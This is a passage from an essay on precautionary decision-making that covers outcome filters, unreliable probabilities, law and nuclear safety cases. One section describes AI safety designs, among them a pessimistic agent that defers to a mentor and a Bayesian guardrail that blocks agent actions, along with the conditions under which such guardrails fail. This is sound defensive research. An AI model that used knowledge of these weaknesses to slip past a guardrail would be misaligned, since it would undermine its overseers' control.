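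Whether an outcome counts as foreseeable also depends on how hard it would have been to discover. Opening a pistol to see whether it is loaded takes a few seconds, so a person who fires it without looking can hardly call the result unforeseeable. A 20-year trial of a new medicine might reveal a rare side effect, but patients would go without the medicine in the meantime. One could compare what an investigation costs with the loss it might prevent. If a $2 million test would certainly detect a fault that would otherwise cause $1 billion in damage, it is worth running when the chance of the fault is above one in 500. But people often don't know that chance until they have run the test. A general rule can probably be no more precise than that people should investigate more when more is at stake.

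Hopster distinguishes uncertainty that exists because research has only just begun from uncertainty that exists because the system is inherently hard to predict. In the first case, more research may be the best precaution. In the second, further research is unlikely to reduce the uncertainty soon, so people should spend their resources on other protections. The outcome can still be foreseeable even if its date is not, as with the collapse of the ice sheet.

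Feasible foreseeability excludes harms that nobody could identify in advance. The worst-case test therefore no longer covers unimagined harms that Hansson's altered earthworm might do, so anyone who still wants to reject the worm needs a different reason. One of the main objections to filters is that it may not be safe to ignore such harms.

### Hansson's tests

All five filters apply to an outcome by itself. Hansson also compares it with what could happen under the alternatives. He calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it concludes that people should take or avoid an action only because the action can lead to some good or bad outcome. For example, enthusiasts argued for developing nanotechnology because it could clear blocked arteries, and critics argued against it because it could allow mind control.

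Arguments from mere possibility can be sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to believe that it is, but he should put it down anyway. But people can produce such arguments without limit. Almost any action, and almost any alternative to it, could start a social conflict that ends in war, so this possibility gives no reason to choose one over another.

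Hansson proposes two tests for finding the possibilities that matter to a choice. In the test of alternative effects, people look for an opposite effect of the same action that is no less plausible and at least as important. Someone may oppose research on brain implants because the implants could control behaviour. But implants could also help disabled people move and feel again, so the possibility of control can't decide the matter alone. In the test of alternative causes, people ask whether the outcome, or another as bad, is no less plausible without the action. Critics of nanotechnology worried that it would divide the world into those with it and those without. Hansson points out that the same could happen with any useful new technology, including whatever people funded in its place.

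The tests also apply to claimed benefits. Supporters claimed that nanotechnology could make it cheap to remove salt from seawater. Without a credible outline of how it would do so, the claim supports research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular, because biotechnology might just as easily provide the solution.

People don't need probabilities to apply the tests, because "no less plausible" includes cases in which they can't tell which possibility is more plausible. An opposing possibility cancels the argument if it is as important as the original, but it has to be more important to reverse the conclusion. Judging importance may be the hardest part because people may disagree, for example, about how much the movement restored by brain implants would make up for a new means of controlling others.

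In the laboratory case, G defeats D under the test of alternative causes, since the destruction of plant life is no less plausible if the government refrains. But if biologists found that one planned experiment could enable the disease to infect every kind of plant, D would be more plausible than G, and the government would have to take D seriously. The tests therefore rule out only speculation that anyone could counter with an equally plausible speculation, and a fear backed by a specific reason can pass them.

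The possibility that the pistol is loaded passes both tests even without evidence that it is loaded. Nothing comparably good could come of pulling the trigger, and putting the pistol down carries no similar danger. A filter that required some sign that this particular pistol was loaded would have excluded the one possibility that ought to settle the choice. This suggests that a strict filter is safest where caution requires a real sacrifice, and that people can use a looser one where it requires none.

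Debates over which outcomes count are rarely settled quickly. Hansson gives the example of a critic who opposes building insect-sized flying robots because armies could use them to attack. A supporter could reply that better intelligence from the robots might make war less likely. If the critic then pointed to terrorists, the supporter could answer that the robots would help to find them. Hansson doesn't decide who is right, but the exchange is useful because each side has to state assumptions it had left out, such as that mutual intelligence prevents wars.

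Looking for counterparts also corrects people's tendency to consider only the possibilities that someone has already raised, and to notice those that support what they already believe. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* makes a similar case about speculative scenarios in neuroethics, which have taken attention away from problems that affect patients now. It recommends answering such scenarios with both science and careful analysis of the argument.

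For possibilities that survive, Hansson refers to his earlier criteria for recognising serious cases, which include novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems in balance. A rise in civil servants' pensions meets none of these, but the altered earthworm meets them all, since it is new, would spread without limit and would change the soil everywhere it went.

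### Less evidence for worse outcomes

Many people think a filter's standard should depend on how bad the outcome is, so that human extinction and a ruined harvest are held to different standards. Under what Hopster calls inverse linkage, the worse the outcome, the less evidence people need to justify a given precaution. Price states the same idea in terms of probability, as a general rule of safety. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts do the reverse, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

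Under inverse linkage, people can get around a filter by imagining a worse outcome, because a bad enough outcome needs hardly any evidence. Hopster prevents this by applying the minimum threshold first. Opponents of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight must first show that they have good grounds to expect catastrophic harm. The size of the catastrophe can make limited evidence sufficient only after they have met that threshold. The 5G claim doesn't meet it, so the number of people the networks would supposedly harm makes no difference.

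Whether this order is stable for extinction depends on whether the minimum applies to probability alone or to probability multiplied by deaths. Suppose a government takes a precaution whenever the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of deaths is at least 10. It then acts on a one in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths, a one in 100,000 chance of a million deaths, and a one in 800 million chance of eight billion. If it also ignores every probability below one in a million, the probability required for action stops falling once a disaster would kill more than 10 million people. The government would ignore a one in 10 million chance of human extinction, which amounts to 800 expected deaths, but act on the one in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths, which amounts to 10.

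So a fixed probability cut-off cancels inverse linkage for the outcomes that people most want it to cover. Price instead lets the threshold fall as the possible harm grows. In an essay about AI, he takes the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. This avoids the government's mistake, but his rule allows the threshold to fall all the way to zero. If people count all the generations that extinction would prevent, the loss may be so large that the faintest suspicion is enough, and D and G would both return to the table.

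The minimum is better read as a requirement about the kind of support an outcome has than about the size of its probability. In Hopster's formulation, a threat can qualify because its probability is non-negligible or because there are good grounds for taking it seriously, and on this reading good grounds are enough. A one in 10 million chance of an asteroid impact would pass, because astronomers can calculate orbits and geologists have found craters. The runaway organism would fail even if someone claimed that its probability was 1 per cent, because no evidence supports the figure. The order is stable on this reading, because making a catastrophe larger adds no evidence that it will happen. Hopster does not fully commit to this reading, as he also thinks that people can in principle combine all their evidence into one probability and compare that with the minimum.

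Even so, disputes about extinction would probably move to what counts as good grounds. Human extinction has no direct precedent, and experts may disagree about every proposed mechanism. Turner and Hartzell warn that if people demand too much evidence, a principle meant for scientific uncertainty will no longer apply to it. But if they demand too little, the principle is again open to Manson's objection. Hopster accepts that the boundary may be vague and contested, and relies on clear cases on either side of it.

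Foreseeability offers another way to take severity into account. The more people could lose, the harder they should try to find out whether the danger is real. A possible extinction might then justify a long investigation before anyone dismissed it as a mere possibility, but the standard of evidence at the end would stay the same. People can't investigate every extinction they can imagine, so they would still have to choose, and Hansson's tests could help them.

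## Filters expressed as sets of probabilities, including in AI agents

People who investigate a possible catastrophe often only partly trust their estimate of its probability. Suppose toxicologists calculate that a food additive has a one in a billion chance of giving someone cancer, but suspect that their model is wrong. A filter with a probability cut-off would exclude the cancer from the worst-case test based on an estimate that the toxicologists doubt. To avoid this, they need to consider both the estimate and how reliable it is.

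### The aggregation puzzle

Carter and Peterson (2014) argue in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that there is no satisfactory way to do this. They call the estimate a first-order probability, and the probability that the estimate is correct a second-order probability. Suppose the second-order probability is only 0.01. Multiplying the two gives 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹, so the less the toxicologists trust their estimate, the safer the additive appears. This conclusion is wrong, because the real chance of cancer could be much higher than one in a billion.

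The toxicologists could instead multiply 0.01 by the probability that the additive is safe. Distrust would then make the additive look less safe, as it should. But Carter and Peterson consider this ad hoc, because there seems to be no good reason to do the calculation this way except that it gives the desired answer.

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each probability. Suppose people ignore a risk only if its estimated probability is below one in a million and they are at least 90 per cent sure that the estimate is correct. They would ignore an estimate of one in 1.1 million held with 90 per cent confidence, but act on an estimate of one in a trillion held with 89 per cent confidence. Separate thresholds always allow such jumps, and combining the two probabilities brings back the first problem. People may also be unsure about the second-order probability, which leads to a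 regress.

Hopster replies that multiplication is correct as long as the outcome stays fixed and is already the worst realistic one. In his example, scientists forecast that the North Sea will rise by at most 1 metre this century. If they doubt the forecast, a larger rise becomes realistic and more caution is reasonable. But if they have already allowed for such doubts and settled on 2 metres as the realistic worst case, weaker evidence for a 2-metre rise makes it less likely that the outcome deserves precautions. Hopster thinks Carter and Peterson's intuition depends on letting the outcome get worse.

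This reply doesn't solve the problem of the additive, where the outcome is always cancer and doubting the estimate still raises the probability assigned to it. Whether doubt should make people worry more or less depends on whether the doubtful evidence was reassuring or alarming. People who distrust a poor study should worry less if it puts the chance of cancer at 10 per cent and nothing else suggests any danger, but more if it puts the chance at one in a billion.

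Multiplication fails in the second case because it leaves something out. The product 10⁻¹¹ is the probability that the estimate is correct and the additive causes cancer. The toxicologists also have to include the chance of cancer if the estimate is wrong, which we can call q:

chance of cancer = 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.99 × q.

If q is one in a million, the total is also about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the original estimate. Simple multiplication and multiplying the probability of safety both rely on unreasonable assumptions about q. The first assumes that q is 0, so a wrong estimate means no danger at all, and the second assumes that q is 1, so a wrong estimate means certain cancer.

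The formula removes the paradox, but the toxicologists have no model for calculating q. If they can say only that q lies between 0 and 10⁻⁴, the chance of cancer lies between 10⁻¹¹ and about 10⁻⁴. They must then decide how much of that range to take seriously.

### Keeping the reliable probabilities

A filter can select probability assignments instead of outcomes. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, proposed a rule with two steps. The chooser first filters the probability assignments, keeping those they judge reliable enough given the available information. The chooser then picks the option whose lowest expected utility under those assignments is highest, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's later formula.

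Their example is a woman invited to bet on tennis matches. She knows the players in one match very well and expects it to be even. She knows nothing about the players in another. If she had to name one probability that a given player would win, she might say a half in both cases. Suppose she can stake $10 on a player for a net gain of $15 if that player wins. For the first match she keeps only the probability of a half, so the bet is worth $2.50 and she accepts it. For the second she keeps every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The bet is worth −$5 at the lowest probability, so she declines.

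Such a filter can give an outcome partial weight. In the crop laboratory case, admitting the runaway organism lowers the project's worst outcome from −30 to −10,000, however unlikely the organism is. Under Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule, the effect on the project's value depends on the probabilities kept. The organism lowers that value by only about 0.01 if none of them gives it more than a one in a million chance, but by about 100 under any assignment that gives it a 1 per cent chance. People would then have to argue about whether anyone has a reliable basis for the 1 per cent, rather than whether the organism is possible.

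The rule doesn't specify how reliable a probability distribution must be to count. *On the Rationality of Decisions with Unreliable Probabilities* (2018) describes a familiar case where the standard Bayesian method gives no definite answer, and argues that a generalisation of the rule is the best available approach. But it acknowledges that Gärdenfors and Sahlin's theory doesn't guarantee an answer there either, and that the generalisation faces several challenges.

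People could avoid choosing a cut-off by averaging all the models, giving more weight to the ones they trust more. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, thinks this is better than relying on a single best guess but less precautionary than looking for conclusions that hold across different models. For example, the economist William Nordhaus used one model in 1991 to argue that only small cuts in greenhouse gas emissions were worthwhile unless climate change turned out to be very damaging. Sprenger argues that even if everyone regarded this model as the best, basing policy on it alone would not be cautious enough. The models also have to differ in structure, because ten versions of one model may all contain the same mistake.

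When there is only one model, people can use a method called info-gap to test how much error in its numbers each option can tolerate. They start with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then find how far the true figures could be from the estimate before an option might fall below the minimum. They choose the option that tolerates the largest error.

Sprenger illustrates the method with the Sumatran rhino. In 1987 conservation biologists compared moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. In Sprenger's simplified figures, captive breeding has an expected utility of 0.159, and each of the other options has 0.086. The scientists recommended captive breeding, and the result was disastrous. In a later info-gap analysis, captive breeding was best only if the estimates were nearly right, and a new reserve did better if the errors were larger.

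However, an analyst who knows how a programme ended may find it easier to choose a method that would have avoided that outcome. The method also covers only errors around the initial estimate. Sprenger acknowledges that if that estimate is grossly wrong, an option that tolerates moderate errors may offer no protection.

### Larger sets for higher stakes

Gärdenfors and Sahlin's filter needs a minimum level of reliability, and the economist Brian Hill makes that level depend on the stakes. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), he imagines a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. Experts disagree somewhat, but the governor thinks a probability of damage of at most one in 100,000 represents their opinions well, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and a developer proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same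 land. The probability that its pollen will reach other farms is the same, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates to rely on the same estimate.

Hill turns the two decisions into bets on an urn with a million balls. The governor is certain that no more than 10,000 are red. Advisers who haven't counted the balls estimate that at most ten are red.

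| Bet | If blue | If red | Value with 10 red balls | Value with 10,000 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | +$10,000 | −$1 million | +$9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Modified maize | +$10 million | −$1 billion | +$9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

A governor who trusts the advisers accepts both bets, and one who relies only on what is certain rejects both. The two decisions must match under any single set of probabilities, because one bet is the other multiplied by a thousand. Hill thinks it reasonable to trust the advisers about the factory but not about the maize.

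His rule represents this with a series of sets, each containing the one before. A wider set supports fewer precise claims, but the chooser has more confidence in each. Hill applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula to one of these sets, and uses a wider set when an option's worst outcome is worse.

The sets can come from statistics. In one of Hill's examples, data on a reactor part put its probability of failure under extreme conditions between 0.0002 and 0.0005 at the 95 per cent confidence level, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 at the 99 per cent level. Suppose using the part saves 0.6 and a failure costs 1,000. The highest expected loss from failure is 0.5 at the 95 per cent level, so the part is worth using, but 0.65 at the 99 per cent level, so it is not. An engineer might accept the 95 per cent level for a smelting plant and insist on 99 per cent for a nuclear reactor.

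This is a form of inverse linkage, since a danger needs less support when the worst outcome is worse. But there must be some basis for choosing the larger set. In the urn example, the governor knows that at most 10,000 balls are red, so even the larger set includes no probability above 1 per cent. There is no similar count of the ways a new technology could cause extinction. If the widest set includes every possible probability, the rule becomes maximin again when the stakes are highest.

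Measuring the stakes by the worst outcome also brings back the problem of speculative disasters. Hill's formal model takes the worst outcome over all states that make any difference to the chooser's preferences. If the runaway organism is one of these states, the laboratory gets a very large set of probabilities, however slight the evidence for the organism. Hill offers this measure only as one reasonable choice. He also mentions using the probability that an outcome falls below some threshold, which would reduce the influence of remote disasters.

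Another difficulty is that different options can have different sets of probabilities. Hill gives the example of an investor who buys shares in the maker of a controversial new vaccine but won't let his daughter have it. He is confident enough in the vaccine to risk money but not his daughter's health. Yet refusing the vaccine also puts her health at risk if the disease is serious. If he demands more confidence that the vaccine is safe than that going without it is safe, the rule may favour refusal for no good reason. Hill also suggests setting the stakes by the worst outcome of any available option, so that the investor would use the same set for both options.

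People may also disagree about how high the stakes are. Carter and Peterson describe a $15 million highway project in Texas that stopped for several weeks in 2012 after a spider from a species believed to be extinct appeared on the site. Environmentalists thought the species' extinction would be a serious loss, and the construction workers did not. If the standard of evidence falls whenever anyone considers a loss severe, it will nearly always be low. Averaging everyone's views doesn't help much either, because developers have an interest in playing down damage and environmental agencies in playing it up. Hill's rule assumes one chooser with one scale of values, so a government has to settle on one scale before applying the rule.

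In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), a person whose confidence is too low for the stakes has no definite preference between the options, rather than assuming the worst. This may describe the governor's hesitation over the modified maize more accurately, but the governor still has to answer the developer. More evidence might help, and Hill (2022) uses the same nested sets to study how people should update beliefs held with different degrees of confidence.

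### When a filtered worst case is less cautious than an average

Although these rules use the least favourable probabilities, they aren't always more cautious than expected utility, because the filter can remove the model that predicts disaster. Suppose a chooser has three models of what an action would do, and refraining is worth 0.

| Model | Weight | Expected value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | +10 |
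| 2 | 0.09 | −5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −1,000 |

Averaged over all three models, the action is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.09 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −1.45, so someone who maximises expected utility refrains. Another chooser might rank the models by weight, keep just enough to cover 85 per cent of the total, and use the lowest value among them. That set contains only model 1, so the action is worth +10 and the chooser goes ahead. If the set has to cover 95 per cent, it also includes model 2 and the value falls to −5. Model 3 is included only when the set has to cover more than 99 per cent.

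At 85 per cent, the rule permits the action however bad the unlikely disaster in model 3 is, even if the prediction is −1 million instead of −1,000. At 95 per cent, the rule can be far stricter than expected utility. If model 3 also predicted +10, the action would have an expected utility of 8.65, but the chooser would still refuse it because of the small loss predicted by model 2.

The result also depends on how people count the models. If they divide model 1 into 18 slightly different versions, each with a weight of 0.05 and a value of +10, the expected utility is still −1.45. But model 2, with a weight of 0.09, now ranks first, so the set covering 85 per cent includes it, and the chooser refuses the action that the same rule permitted before.

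Hill's rule would keep model 3 in the set if a possible loss of 1,000 required the set to cover, say, 99.5 per cent of the weight. But the chooser has to look at model 3 to know that the stakes are that high. A chooser who filters first and measures the stakes afterwards will see only a gain of 10 and conclude that a narrow set is good enough.

A simpler safeguard is to use the filtered rule alongside expected utility instead of replacing it. An action must then have an expected utility over all the models at least as high as refraining's, and an acceptable value under every model in the set. This requires accepting the weights as real probabilities, which is reasonable if the 0.01 comes from long experience with similar models, but much less so if someone made it up to complete the calculation.

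### A pessimistic agent

Computer scientists have used sets of this kind in designs for AI systems. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that learns to earn rewards. The agent assigns weights to a large class of models of the world and adjusts them as it makes observations. At each step it keeps the models with the most weight, adding them in order until their total weight passes a parameter β, between 0 and 1. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models kept. In the three-model example, this rule would permit the action with a β of 0.85 but not with a β of 0.95.

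A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it might never learn which of its pessimistic predictions are wrong. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it defer to a mentor, who could be a human or an existing system known to be safe. When the mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's own pessimistic plan, the agent can let the mentor choose the action and learn from the result.

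They prove two main results. The first is that in the long run the agent does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero. The second is that by setting β high enough, the designers can make the probability that the agent will not cause an event that has never happened before as close to 1 as they choose. They don't have to describe the event in advance, which is useful because they can't list every way a capable system might go wrong.

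The second result requires the agent's class of models to include a pessimistic counterpart to every model that fits the evidence. The counterpart makes the same predictions until the unprecedented event, then predicts no further reward. Since the event hasn't happened, observations fit both models equally well, and the pessimistic one keeps its share of the weight. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the pessimistic model and avoids the event.

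This agent deliberately takes mere possibilities into account, and it can avoid the paralysis that Manson described because it has a mentor. If one pessimistic model predicts disaster from acting and another predicts disaster from not acting, the agent can leave the decision to the mentor. But the mentor then has to choose between the same two dangers, and the guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. An agent that avoids everything unprecedented will also miss unprecedented benefits.

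The proofs assume that the agent's class of models includes the true model of the world, and the agent needs far more computing power than any real system has. The theory also doesn't identify a safe β for a particular event. A high β protects against events that are complicated to describe, but it also makes the agent depend on its mentor for longer.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) proved that when some mistakes are irreparable, an agent must in general either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations. Cohen and Hutter's agent also stops asking eventually, but only because its model class is assumed to contain the truth. Neither result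 guarantees safety in a situation unlike anything the mentor has shown the agent.

### A guardrail that looks for the most alarming plausible theory

The second design puts the caution in a separate system. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause some specified harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. Different theories may fit the evidence but give very different probabilities of harm, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on the probability under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

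One version applies when the observations are independent and come from the same source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, selects the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its warning. Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give probabilities of harm of 0.001 per cent, 1 per cent and 90 per cent. The products are 0.000009, 0.0009 and 0.009, so the guardrail selects the third theory and warns of a 90 per cent chance of harm. An average over the theories would give about 1 per cent. The guardrail's figure is higher because it uses the weights only to select a theory, not to scale down that theory's probability of harm.

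With enough data, this warning is at least as high as the true probability of harm. But this isn't guaranteed at the start, and an AI agent's observations are rarely independent because its actions affect what it observes next.

For that case, the guardrail keeps every theory whose weight is above a threshold set by a parameter α, and uses the highest probability of harm among them. The proof relies on evidence being unlikely to count heavily against the true theory. If that theory starts with a weight of w, the probability that its weight ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. So if w is one in 1,000 and the designers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure, they have to keep theories with weights as small as one in 100,000. There is then at least a 99 per cent chance that the true theory stays in the set at every step and the bound holds throughout.

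This answers the main objection to the 85 per cent set, because the size of the set now depends on the chance of discarding the true theory. But designers don't know w, since they don't know which theory is true. If they guess too high, the guardrail may discard the true theory, and if they guess very low, it may keep so many alarming theories that it blocks nearly everything. The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the guardrail can calculate the weights exactly.

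Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with several arms, which explodes if a payout is too large. The agent earns more reward from larger payouts, so the guardrail has to limit how well it does. They compared their bounds with a guardrail that averages over theories and one that is given the true theory. A smaller α includes more theories and prevents more explosions, but it also blocks safe choices and reduces the agent's reward. A computer can check the theories directly in such a small problem, but not for an agent that writes software or runs a laboratory.

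*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and other colleagues, gave this idea a larger role in its proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own. The system would generate theories to explain data and answer questions while accounting for its uncertainty, and it could also serve as a guardrail for more dangerous AI agents. The proposal is a research plan, and its guarantees would depend on how well a neural network can approximate calculations that the theorems treat as exact. Ordinary accuracy tests might miss an error in a theory with a weight of one in 100,000, because it would hardly change the average prediction, but the warning could depend on that theory.

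## How such limits have worked in law, nuclear safety and physics

So far, these limits have been tested only on problems such as a simulated slot machine. Lawyers, nuclear engineers and physicists have for decades excluded some outcomes from consideration, and some of those outcomes have since happened.

### The American worst-case rule

The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires American federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, wrote a rule for cases where an agency can't tell what the effects will be. If important information was too expensive or impossible to obtain with existing methods, the agency had to weigh the need for the action against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case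 analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was. The notice that replaced the rule reprints it (Council on Environmental Quality, 1986).

The rule set no standard that the worst case had to meet, so it was not a worst-case test. An agency could describe a catastrophe, call it unlikely and proceed. The rule also had no explicit outcome filter, but agencies soon tried to read one into it. In *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark*, a case about spraying herbicides on public forests, the government argued that the rule covered only reasonably probable effects. Two other courts had already rejected that reading. One had required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the improbable loss of a tanker's entire cargo at a proposed oil port.

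In 1983 the Council proposed a probability threshold below which agencies would not need a worst-case analysis. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* objected that the existing rule required very little. If an agency didn't know what its plan would do, and couldn't or wouldn't find out, it had to consider the worst that might happen "before it plunges ahead". The Council withdrew the proposal and later rewrote the rule instead.

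In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality dropped the requirement for worst-case analysis, which it thought could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies now had to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" harms. When information was missing, they had to say so, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and assess the harm by methods that scientists generally accept. "Reasonably foreseeable" harms expressly included low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence, was not pure conjecture and stayed within the "rule of reason". Under that judicial doctrine, agencies need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

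The new rule's wording is closer to a test of scientific plausibility than to the probability threshold Weiss describes in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*. The Council declined to require agencies to state probabilities, though it encouraged them to when they had reliable figures. It also required them to report "responsible opposing views" that met the same scientific standard. The rule would therefore cover an improbable catastrophe with a well-understood mechanism but might exclude a more likely one that nobody had studied.

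Agencies also had to obtain missing information if it was essential to the choice and the overall cost of obtaining it was not exorbitant. This duty resembles feasible foreseeability, except that the Council did not require agencies to weigh the cost of a study against the severity of the harm it might reveal, so an agency could reject a study as too expensive however large that harm might be.

### A ski resort and an oil railway

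The Supreme Court considered the withdrawal of the worst-case rule in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort with 16 lifts on a mountain in Washington State. The state's game department warned that the local mule deer herd might shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a loss of 15 per cent. An appeals court held that if the Forest Service couldn't assess the effect properly, it had to prepare a worst-case analysis, because the old rule had only written down what courts already required. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It found that earlier cases had required agencies to describe uncertain harms but not to use worst-case analysis, and that the Council on Environmental Quality had given good reasons for abandoning the method.

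A worst-case analysis might not have changed much. The impact statement already reported the state's more pessimistic view, and the Court remarked that the Act would have allowed the resort even if the Forest Service had expected to lose the whole herd. The filter affected only what officials had to consider, because the Act, in the Court's words, "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

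Five weeks before the decision, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled over ten million gallons of oil. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* calls the timing ironic. But the spill is poor evidence against the 1986 filter, because tankers were known to run aground and such an accident would have qualified for analysis under both versions of the rule. The problem was that emergency crews couldn't contain a spill of that size.

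A more recent decision excludes outcomes for a different reason. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a railway that would carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. An appeals court had found that more drilling at one end and more refining at the other were reasonably foreseeable effects, which the government should have analysed more fully. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. It held that the Act did not require the agency to consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference. More drilling is a plausible result of building an oil railway, but an agency may now leave out such a harm, even with excellent evidence for it, because it would come from someone else's project. None of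 the five filters described earlier excludes outcomes on that ground.

By then the Council had withdrawn its regulations. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed it to issue them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect on 11 April 2025, and the Council's final rule of the same title (2026) confirmed the removal the following January. The Act still uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", but the shared definition that expressly included improbable catastrophes is no longer in force.

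Each agency now follows its own procedures. The Department of Agriculture, for example, completed its changes in April 2026, citing both the Council's withdrawal and the railway decision, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *USDA Issues Final Rule Implementing Changes to NEPA Regulations* (2026). Agencies probably have more room to leave out unlikely disasters than at any time since 1978.

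### One fire, two verdicts

In the English law of negligence, courts judge whether harm was foreseeable after it has happened. In 1951 engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire, and burned the wharf and two other ships. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from New South Wales, ruled on the fire twice. In 1961 the owners of the wharf lost, because the trial judge had found that nobody on the *Wagon Mound* could reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, reported in 1967, the owners of the damaged ships won. On the evidence in their case, a competent ship's engineer would have known that such a fire was possible, though very rare.

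The wharf's owners had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because their own welders had kept working above the oil and the argument would have made them look careless too. Whether the court could treat the fire as foreseeable therefore depended partly on who had an interest in proving it.

Lord Reid, who gave the second judgment, held that even a very small risk is real if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would not brush it aside as far-fetched. (The better-known phrase "far-fetched or fanciful" comes from an Australian judgment of 1980 that followed his.) A reasonable person may still neglect a small risk, but only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The *Wagon Mound*'s engineers had no such reason, because closing a valve would have cost nothing and saved the oil. As in Hansson's example of the pistol, a remote possibility is enough to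 require caution when caution costs nothing. Under the American rule, by contrast, whether an impact statement had to include a harm did not depend on the expense of avoiding it.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

Nuclear engineers must decide in advance which accidents a plant has to withstand without a dangerous release of radiation. These are called design-basis accidents. A typical example is a break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Designers assume that the pipe breaks, however unlikely that is, and show that the safety systems can still cool the reactor. This is a worst-case test in which the plant must meet a fixed minimum standard of safety. The list of design-basis accidents determines which outcomes the test covers, and regulators traditionally demanded much less protection against anything beyond it.

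At Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, the list included a tsunami. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally allowed for a wave of 3.1 metres, based on one that crossed the ocean from Chile in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method that relied mainly on the earthquakes known to have struck each part of the coast. On 11 March 2011 a wave of roughly 14 metres flooded the site and disabled most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

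TEPCO had already calculated that a wave this high was possible. A government research body had warned in 2002 that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including the stretch near Fukushima that had no record of one. It estimated the chance of one somewhere along the trench at about 20 per cent within 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake near the plant and calculated a maximum water height of 15.7 metres. Senior managers doubted the assumption behind the figure, asked a society of civil engineers to study it, and left the plant as it was in the meantime.

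The filter was faulty, and TEPCO also misapplied the evidence it had. The method that produced the 5.7 metres counted the absence of a recorded earthquake as evidence against a future one, although written records cover only a brief part of a fault's history. Any plant that used this method would have overlooked the same kind of risk. But by 2008 the larger wave had a known mechanism, official scientific support and a calculated height. It would have passed a filter of scientific plausibility or feasible foreseeability, and TEPCO excluded it by waiting for more certainty. A commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that people could and should have prevented it.

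The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO had modelled in 2008, and the tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant over a wider front. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court cleared the government of liability, partly because a sea wall built to the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for four former TEPCO executives to pay about 13 trillion yen, finding that they had not had enough warning. These rulings weaken the claim that a sea wall would have saved the plant. They are less convincing as a case against watertight doors and generators on higher ground, which might have helped against a wave of almost any size and would have cost far less.

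### Burning the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat released would make more of them fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. Unlike engineers, who can consult records of past tsunamis, they were worried about something that had never happened and that they could not safely test.

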